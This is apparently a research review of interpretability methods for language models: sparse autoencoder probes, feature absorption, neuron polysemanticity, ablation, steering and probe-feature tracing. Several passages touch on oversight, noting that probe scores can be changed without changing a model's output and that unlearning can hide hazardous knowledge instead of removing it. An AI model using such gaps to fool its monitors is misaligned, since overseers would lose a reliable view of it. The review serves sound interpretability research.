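When concepts are rare, sparsity instead favors giving each concept its own feature. If A and B are on/off concepts that each appear independently in 10% of inputs, an average of 0.2 features are active per input when each concept has its own feature, compared with 0.37 when the features are A + B and A − B. Sparsity is therefore a better guide to concepts like "mentions hockey" than to concepts that divide texts into two large groups.

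The last reason is causal role. If a later neuron computes ReLU(f₁ − 1), it depends only on f₁ and is active only for French questions. A + B is the more natural feature for explaining that neuron, even though it mixes two of our labels.

### Probes on sparse autoencoder latents

Unlike a rotation, a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations only approximately, so it can lose information. Developers accept this in the hope that each concept will occupy only one or a few latents.

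*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse probes on autoencoder latents with probes on the same number of residual-stream coordinates, using more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The 35 yes/no tasks come from five datasets and include identifying professions in short biographies, the language of a document and the topic of a news article. For each task, the benchmark averages each latent over the text, selects the k latents whose means differ most between yes and no examples, and fits a linear probe to them on 4,000 examples. All the autoencoders did significantly better than the residual-stream coordinates, which scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

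This is a weak baseline, since the architecture does not align residual-stream coordinates with concepts. Beating it shows that latents are better axes than nearly arbitrary ones, but not that they are better than neurons.

Scores for different autoencoders fell within a narrow range, so small differences between them may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise by running the test five times on one public autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. Chanin also ran a newer version of the test that uses 113 datasets and tunes the probe by cross-validation. The last column shows how far apart the scores from two single runs must be for the difference to be trusted at the 95% level, for one latent and then for five.

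| Test | Accuracy, one latent | Accuracy, five latents | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.035 / 0.012 |
| 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.004 / 0.008 |

Going from one latent to five adds 13 points on the smaller collection but about 4 on the larger one. The autoencoder is the same in both rows, so the tasks and the fitting method heavily affect how distributed concepts seem to be. The number of latents can also change which autoencoder looks best. Chanin compared four versions of one design that differed in a single setting. On the five-dataset test, their rankings with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

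Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes on latents could beat ordinary probes on a model's activations in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected the 113 datasets that the newer test uses, with tasks ranging from identifying an athlete's sport to predicting whether a headline made the front page. Most of their results come from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of each text. Their latent probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

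To keep latents from looking good just because one of many probes happened to score well on the test set, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, then recorded its AUROC on the test set. They did this both with and without latent probes among the options.

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, slightly lower average |
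| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression on average |
| Changed test data | Eight datasets, some with translated text | Usually worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression.

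One task in the changed test data was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. When they tried the phrase in other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The latent therefore represents an English phrase, although the English dataset alone makes the concept look localised there. If the model represents the idea of a living room at all, it must do so elsewhere as well.

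Earlier researchers at Anthropic had found that latent probes had a slight advantage over ordinary probes on raw activations. They took each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a text, and did the same with each raw coordinate. But the maximum of each coordinate depends on the choice of axes. For two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), it gives (1, 1), but if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, take the maximum, and rotate back, we get (0, 1). The comparison therefore put ordinary probes at a disadvantage.

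Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, latent probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the latent probes instead took the maximum over tokens, and the ordinary probes still read only the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to read.

These results weaken the case for using latents as a monitoring tool, but they provide little evidence about how localised concepts are. An ordinary linear probe can already use any direction, so a change of basis can help only by making better directions easier to find when data are poor. Latents might not help in this way even if each concept needs only a few of them. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes using more latents performed better, so a few latents usually did not contain all the useful information.

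### Feature splitting and feature absorption

In *feature splitting*, a concept that has one latent in a small autoencoder has several narrower latents in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B using a token's first letter, a concept whose correct labels are known. In one autoencoder, they found two latents for tokens that start with L, one active on lowercase "l" and the other on uppercase "L". A sparse probe's F1 rose sharply when it could use both latents. For "N", a second latent made little difference.

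Splitting turns SINGLE into something like SUBTYPES. This makes the features little harder to interpret, because "starts with lowercase l" is as clear as "starts with L", but it changes the accuracy curve, completeness and the FMS. Low completeness, such as Mueller and colleagues found, can therefore be partly due to how finely an autoencoder divides concepts.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Another autoencoder had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent for variants of the word "short" was active instead. This second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other tokens, so it contributed a similar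 amount along the probe direction.

Chanin and colleagues then set the "short" latent to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. After they removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The "short" latent had evidently taken over the information that the word starts with S.

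This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Every "short" token also starts with S. Suppose the two concepts have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. With a separate latent for each concept, "short" activates both at strength 1, and the penalty is 2. A single latent along the combined direction can reconstruct the same activations at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the latent for "short" includes "starts with S" and the general "starts with S" latent stays inactive on that token.

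The researchers confirmed this with four artificial concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. When the researchers made one concept occur only with another, more general one, the latent for the general concept stopped responding whenever the specific concept was present. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption increased with width, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow latents together.

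Absorption gives the accuracy curve a long tail. Suppose a latent is active on 95% of words that start with S and on no other words. It is 97.5% accurate on balanced data, and a probe can gain the remaining 2.5 points only by adding a latent for each absorbed word. If 50 equally common words are absorbed, the probe needs 51 latents for perfect accuracy. A developer who relies on the main latent alone would consistently miss the absorbed cases, which matters more for a concept like "is deceptive" than for "starts with S".

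Wider and sparser autoencoders show more feature splitting and absorption, so the number of latents that carry a concept depends partly on the autoencoder. Guided autoencoders use labels to reserve one latent for a concept, so the resulting localisation is partly an effect of that choice.

### Concepts without a single direction

Some concepts may have several directions, rather than the single one assumed so far. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied models such as CLIP that represent images and text in one shared space. They trained separate autoencoders on images and captions, then found the best latent in each autoencoder for each of 65 kinds of object, such as those labelled in a photograph and named in its caption. The average cosine distance between the matching directions was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees.

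Separately trained autoencoders can differ by chance, but distances were smaller between pairs trained on the same kind of input. The researchers also proved that, when active concepts are rare enough, an autoencoder with enough latents can minimise its error by using one latent for the image direction and another for the text direction. The concept "jet" then needs two latents over the whole dataset, but only one for images alone or captions alone.

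Other concepts may lie on a curve or surface, which researchers call a *concept manifold*. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) cites Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. On the axis from the center through Monday, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days, and the same threshold works for each other day on its own axis, so a linear probe can detect any day. But no single axis shows the order of the week, because the ring needs two dimensions.

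In MIXED PAIR, rotating the axes can give each concept its own feature. But a ring remains two-dimensional whatever axes we choose, so researchers should measure it with a two-dimensional subspace instead of looking for a single feature that represents it.

A sparse autoencoder can cover such a ring with latents that point to different parts of it. Seven latents are enough for the seven days of the week, but there is no obvious number of latents for a continuous cycle such as the time of day. If m latents are evenly spaced around the circle and only one is active at a time, the largest reconstruction error is sin(180°/m) times the radius. This error is 38% of the radius with eight latents and 10% with 32, and it keeps shrinking as the autoencoder grows. An observer could mistake the 32 latents for 32 concepts, or conclude that one concept is highly distributed, when the model has a single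 two-dimensional variable.

Hewitt's own experiments challenge a broader assumption, the *linear representation hypothesis*, that a network represents high-level concepts as directions. On this view, moving further along a direction strengthens its concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt found a single direction that made language models perform four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how much of it he added to the activations. He also found two vectors that each made a model perform one task but together made it perform an unrelated third task.

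Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so one objection is that they may not be directions the model normally uses. He replies that nobody has a defensible definition of a natural direction, and that averages of activations and autoencoder latents are no more natural than his vectors. His point about the definition is fair, but the experiments show only that a direction can mean different things at different strengths, not how often this happens when a model reads ordinary text. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but argues that researchers should not assume so in advance.

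### The dispute over neurons

The usual argument for autoencoders is that neurons are a bad basis. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson still described neurons as polysemantic, with each one contributing to several concepts depending on context (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Several researchers challenged this view that year.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with latents by looking for circuits. A *circuit* here is a set of units that is enough to produce a behaviour when every other unit is fixed at its average value. The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked the neurons and latents of Llama 3.1 8B separately by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested circuits of different sizes on 40 new pairs.

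Circuit size depended on which values researchers counted as neurons. Earlier studies had used the outputs of an MLP block, which are weighted sums of its neurons written in the coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations just after the nonlinearity, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity makes the neuron basis privileged. The earlier studies had therefore compared autoencoders with a poor basis, much like the raw coordinates in SAEBench.

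At first, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of latents. The gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, a different way of estimating each unit's effect. About 200 neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. The researchers also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and chose 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer.

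The main comparison covers four simple sentence patterns, and a circuit can be sparse even if some of its neurons have more than one meaning. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, examines the meanings of individual neurons. In current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign separately as a *pole*. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

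These figures are far higher than earlier ones. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. A 2023 OpenAI project started by Cammarata found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

He also argues that much apparent polysemanticity arises because the set of things a neuron detects grows in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated to someone who sees only the final neuron. As further evidence, he retrained an image classifier, InceptionV1, with architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The share of interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from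 almost zero to between 99% and 100%.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and he warns against treating it as precise. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a lower threshold makes its job look broader. The idea of growth by small steps also makes it easier to count a mixed neuron as having one job. It is hard to see what steps would connect "prime factors" with "International Coven", which both activated one neuron in the smallest Pythia model, although that model is much smaller and older than Qwen3-32B.

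*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges and colleagues, is the technical companion to the essay. It finds that most neurons have a single or dominant role, but this result depends on grouping a neuron's activations by the computations they take part in rather than by the texts that cause them.

Tigges and colleagues also tested how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a few groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. In every layer, they set the least active 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They kept different neurons for different tokens, so the test doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons altogether.

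In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran this test in reverse on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model must keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token. The other families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, showed the same pattern.

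| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether larger models are "cleaner" therefore depends on whether we use the share or the number of neurons. The share measures how sparse the activity is. The number matters more to someone who wants to read the computation behind one prediction, and 286,000 neurons are far too many to read. Part of the increase in number may come from the test, because larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them a smaller absolute error.

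According to the post, the original figure of 7.8% is also questionable. Tigges and colleagues left Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12%. Both shares are still lower than those of the Gemma 3 models.

Another problem is that an expert's neurons may look selective because the model has already sorted the tokens it sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the model's own sorting, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The post doesn't include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. It also doesn't test Cammarata's 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately.

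testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text might fail on nonsense, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, or on attempts to bypass its safety training. These unusual inputs are where developers most need the descriptions to hold.

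The residual stream and the neurons may work differently, which could explain part of the disagreement. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. She argues that information must be compressed much more in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In Llama 3 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. If she is right, a concept could have one neuron in an MLP block but share dimensions with many other concepts in the stream.

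### One job per neuron and many neurons per concept

Cammarata's estimate describes what each neuron does, but whether a concept is distributed depends on how many neurons represent it. In the table of importances used for disentanglement and completeness, the first is read from the rows and the second from the columns. The two can differ widely, as in VOTES, which has a disentanglement of 1.00 and a completeness of 0.01. If each of 10,000 neurons represented one concept, and together they represented 500 concepts, each concept would have 20 neurons on average.

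The answer also depends on how narrowly we define concepts. In MIXED PAIR, the positive pole of f₁ is active only for French questions, and the negative pole only for non-French statements. One pole of f₂ is active only for French statements, and the other only for non-French questions. An auditor who counts combinations such as "French question" as single concepts would find that each pole represents exactly one concept. But "is French" is still spread over two features, and disentanglement for French and questions is still 0. A neuron may represent something narrower than the concept we are looking for, or a combination of two concepts that we listed separately.

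The same applies to facts, which Shone and Dunlap found spread over many neurons that mostly represent related concepts. The reverse happens in the earlier example of French text and chess notation, where a single polysemantic neuron represents both concepts and no other neuron represents either.

Counting active neurons doesn't show how distributed the concepts are. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token could represent 286,000 concepts with one neuron each, or 2,860 concepts with 100 neurons each. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to repeat the test for one concept at a time and measure the damage to that concept instead of the average loss.

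## Whether the network uses the features a probe finds

A probe's accuracy shows where a researcher can read a concept, but the network's later layers may read it somewhere else or not at all. Suppose that in COPIES, the next layer reads only the seventh of the ten identical features and uses it to give a yes/no answer about the concept. A probe with an L1 penalty may put all its weight on the first copy and be perfectly accurate, even though the network ignores that copy. The table shows how to tell the identical copies apart by changing the activations while the network runs.

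| Change | Accuracy of the probe on copy 1 | Accuracy of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Copy 1 set to zero | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Copy 7 set to zero | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All ten set to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Removing a feature

An *ablation* fixes a feature at a constant value, usually zero or the feature's average, and measures how the network's output changes. Some features are never normally zero. If a feature varies between 5 and 6, setting it to zero gives the next layer an input unlike any in its training, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to the concept. Using the average removes the same information with less disruption.

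If an ablation has no effect, the network may still use the feature. Suppose the next layer in COPIES adds up all ten copies and outputs "yes" when the total is above 0.5. Removing copy 1 still changes nothing, because the other nine are enough. To test whether the network reads copy 1, we can set the other nine to zero instead. The output stays correct if the layer adds up all the copies, but accuracy falls to chance if it reads only copy 7.

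Such redundancy could explain why removing one French neuron barely affected the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues tested. Shu found that every quarter of a layer can carry a trace of the same change, which also suggests that single ablations will often miss something.

A large effect can also mislead. In MIXED PAIR, suppose the network recovers A ("is French") from half the sum of the two features and B ("is a question") from half their difference. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the network's accuracy for A from 1.0 to 0.75, and its accuracy for B also falls to 0.75. Researchers who measure only A would miss the effect on B and could wrongly conclude that the first feature represents only French.

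In an early ablation study, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) removed units from image classifiers and compared the loss of accuracy with each unit's class selectivity (the CCMAS measure described earlier). Selectivity was a poor guide to importance, and removing a unit that responded mainly to one class often reduced accuracy no more than removing any other unit.

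However, accuracy over all classes can hide serious damage to one of them. If a unit is essential for recognising just one of 1,000 equally common classes, removing it lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou et al., 2018) found that removing a single unit hardly changed overall accuracy but significantly damaged accuracy on particular classes. The weaknesses of CCMAS may also help explain why it predicted importance badly.

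### Erasing a concept, or adding more of it

In amnesic probing, researchers erase a concept from a whole layer and then run the rest of the network, so they don't have to guess which features the network uses. Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing*. They used iterative nullspace projection to erase grammatical properties from BERT, then measured how well it still predicted hidden words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

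Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations did much more damage than removing random directions. Erasing information about phrase boundaries did almost no damage, although probes could detect them accurately. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT relied on the property.

The size of the damage depends on how much else the erasure removes, and iterative projection can remove many more dimensions than LEACE. Removing random directions controls for the number of dimensions lost, but not for the loss of other concepts correlated with the target. If erasure does no damage, the network may still use the concept, because iterative projection and LEACE hide it only from linear predictors, and later layers are not linear.

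Steering increases a feature instead of removing it. If the output changes as expected, the feature can influence it, but this doesn't show that the feature does so on ordinary text. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 3), and the feature a never exceeds 1 on ordinary text. The neuron then always outputs 0, so the feature has no effect through it. Steering a to 10 makes the neuron output 7, and the network may respond strongly to a signal it would otherwise never receive.

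### Latents that detect a word and latents that produce it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether the latents that respond to certain words also make a model produce them. They first gave each latent a list of 20 tokens using the *logit lens*. This method treats the latent's direction as if it were the model's final representation and finds the tokens that the model would then predict. They defined two scores:

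- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on its list.
- The *output score* measures what happens when the researchers turn the latent up sharply after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It is roughly the probability that the model then gives to its most likely token from the list.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering did not make the model write "primary", and strong steering made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had "hair" at the top of its list, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

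The researchers sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often produced words associated with their concept rather than the word for the concept itself. For example, steering a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

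Choosing latents by their output score improved steering. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. Using only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of this improvement is built into the method, because the output score and the test both count tokens from the same list.

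AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It rates each text on whether it contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table gives the combined scores for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench originally reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Latents, rerun without selection | 0.29 | 0.39 |
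| Latents, rerun with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench figures. Compared with their own rerun, however, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The average after selection also leaves out concepts whose latents failed the test, while the scores for other methods cover all the concepts.

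The experiment shows that a latent's activations are a poor guide to its effect on the output, but not that a model has two rival representations of each word. A model has to recognise words before it can choose the next one, so early latents may detect a word and pass the information to later ones that affect the output. The scores apply only to concepts that a list of tokens can capture, so they may not cover concepts like deception.

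Latents chosen by their activations also steered more weakly in Mueller and colleagues' experiments. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Among these top latents, those whose directions were close to a probe's tended to steer about equally well. The researchers suggest adding latents for other fragments of a split concept, so a probe's direction may still help find features that matter.

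### Tracing the features behind a probe's score

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) compares the features that produce a probe's score with those that produce the model's next token. In their example, a harassment report quotes a toxic comment, and the model may continue with a harmless word such as "removed". Explaining that choice wouldn't explain how the model recognised the comment as toxic.

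The researchers replaced the MLP blocks of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with cross-layer transcoders, whose sparse features can contribute to the outputs of several later blocks. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning. The reasoning probe distinguished questions that need several steps from questions that need one fact. For each prompt, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the probe's score and, separately, to the next token. They kept the features that accounted for 80% of each effect.

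They then removed three groups of features in turn: those that mattered only for the probe, only for the token, or for both. The table gives the average probe score in Gemma after each removal and the share of prompts for which the model's top next-token prediction changed.

| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe only | Token only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 / 0% | 101.8 / 100% | 36.5 / 38% |
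| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 / 0% | 28.7 / 100% | 0.6 / 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 / 0% | −20.9 / 92% | −11.2 / 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 / 25% | 41.8 / 100% | 2.9 / 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the probe's score by more than half but never changed the next token. Removing the token-only features always changed the next token but hardly affected the score. A developer could therefore change a toxicity probe's score without changing the model's next token.

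Palit and colleagues' counts show considerable overlap between the features behind the probe's score and those behind the next token, although they describe the two sets as largely non-overlapping. In Gemma, about 166 of the 356 features behind the toxicity score (47%) also mattered for the next token. Across both models and all four concepts, the share ranged from 40% to 64%. For every concept except sentiment, removing the shared features in Gemma changed the probe's score more than removing the features that mattered only for that score.

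The two exclusive groups separate cleanly partly because of how the researchers formed them. A feature counted as probe-only because its estimated effect on the next token was small, so removing it should rarely change that token. The ablations mainly confirm that the estimates were accurate. They also measure the effect on only the next token, but a model that has detected a toxic quote might use that information several sentences later.

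The results for Llama were less clear. Removing the probe-only sentiment features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40, far past zero, and removing the shared toxicity features raised the toxicity score instead of lowering it. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, so there was little to trace. The researchers did not compare their groups with random sets of features of the same size in either model. Such baselines matter because even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out.

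Tracing a probe's score can also reveal what the probe responds to. Two features in Gemma's first layer explained much of the toxicity score. One was active on insults about people's intelligence and the other on swear words and slurs, so the probe may detect offensive vocabulary more than an intention to harm. The second feature was also the strongest predictor of the sentiment score. It appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so the researchers describe it there as a feature for the style of film reviews. Neither of their two descriptions covers everything the feature responds to.

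### How many units a task depends on

Ablating one unit at a time misses a unit's role when other units can fill it. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) therefore consider combinations of units in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*. A *mask* specifies which units to keep on and which to set to zero. Most ablation studies choose a mask and measure the network's performance. Nam and colleagues instead estimate which masks are likely, given that the network performed well. They weight each mask by p/(1 − p), where p is the network's performance with that mask. A performance of 0.95 gives a mask a weight of 19, and a performance of 0.5 gives it a weight of 1.

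If q is the weighted share of masks in which a unit is on, the unit's *importance* is 1 − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of a yes/no variable with probability q. A unit that makes no difference is on in half of the successful masks, so its importance is 0. A unit that must stay on has an importance close to 1, and so does one that must stay off because it interferes with the task. Adding up the importance of all the units gives the *distributedness* of the task:

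distributedness = d − Σ H(qᵢ), where d is the number of units

For example, suppose a version of COPIES has three copies, and performance is 0.95 when the network can use the concept and 0.5 when it can't. The result depends on how the next layer reads the copies.

| How the next layer reads the copies | Share of masks with a given copy on | Distributedness |
|---|---|---|
| It reads only one copy | 0.95 for that copy, 0.50 for the others | 0.71 |
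| It needs all three copies | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Any one copy is enough | 0.57 | 0.04 |

All three cases have the same activations and the same accuracy curve, but different scores. The measure therefore captures how the network uses the layer, which no probe can do. The score is high when the network needs many units, and close to zero when many units can replace one another. A low score could mean that the network barely uses the layer or that the layer is highly redundant.

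Nam and colleagues applied the method to a small network that had learned facts about 350 animals. Each of its 36 tasks was to predict one kind of property, such as an animal's category, and a separate layer represented which task to perform. Many units in that layer were strongly active during a task but had low importance for it.

For whole tasks, distributedness had a correlation of 0.92 with the sum of the activations, which is much easier to compute. However, distributedness correlated more strongly than the sum did with the order in which the network learned the tasks (0.75 compared with 0.57). Tasks that the network learned early tended to rely on more units.

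The researchers also compared the entropy of whole masks with the sum of the entropies of single units. The entropy of whole masks was only 4.62% lower on average, and they concluded that the units worked mostly independently. But a small difference doesn't rule out redundancy. In the three-copy example where any copy is enough, the difference is just 3.7%, even though the copies are perfect substitutes. The method would be harder to apply to a language model, because the number of possible masks doubles with each added unit.

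### What neurons add to the output

A neuron in a language model affects later layers by multiplying one fixed vector by its activation and adding the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. The texts that activate a neuron show when it adds this vector, but identifying what it adds requires examining the vector itself.

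In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron can give a misleading picture of what it does. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream, although it looks polysemantic when judged by these inputs. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

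Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once (about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases). This doesn't contradict the evidence that neurons respond to unrelated phrases, since that evidence concerns inputs, not what neurons contribute. The finding also doesn't rule out a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at different times. A neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and the opposite vector, which might have an unrelated meaning, when its activation is negative.

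With facts, by contrast, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model gave a wrong answer, because models recall a fact through several paths. For instance, separate neurons for France, for European capitals and for Paris might each make "Paris" a more likely answer, and the model could still answer correctly without any one of them. If a model still gets a fact right after one neuron is removed, that is therefore weak evidence that the neuron plays no part in recalling it.

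The neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented concepts related to it. A fact can therefore be distributed across many contributing neurons even though researchers can interpret each contribution. In VOTES, by contrast, a feature is connected to the concept only by agreeing with it 70% of the time.

In the second part of the study, neurons chosen partly by their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The researchers also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models answer fewer questions on the subject correctly, but most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer therefore can't confirm that a model has lost the knowledge just by asking it questions.
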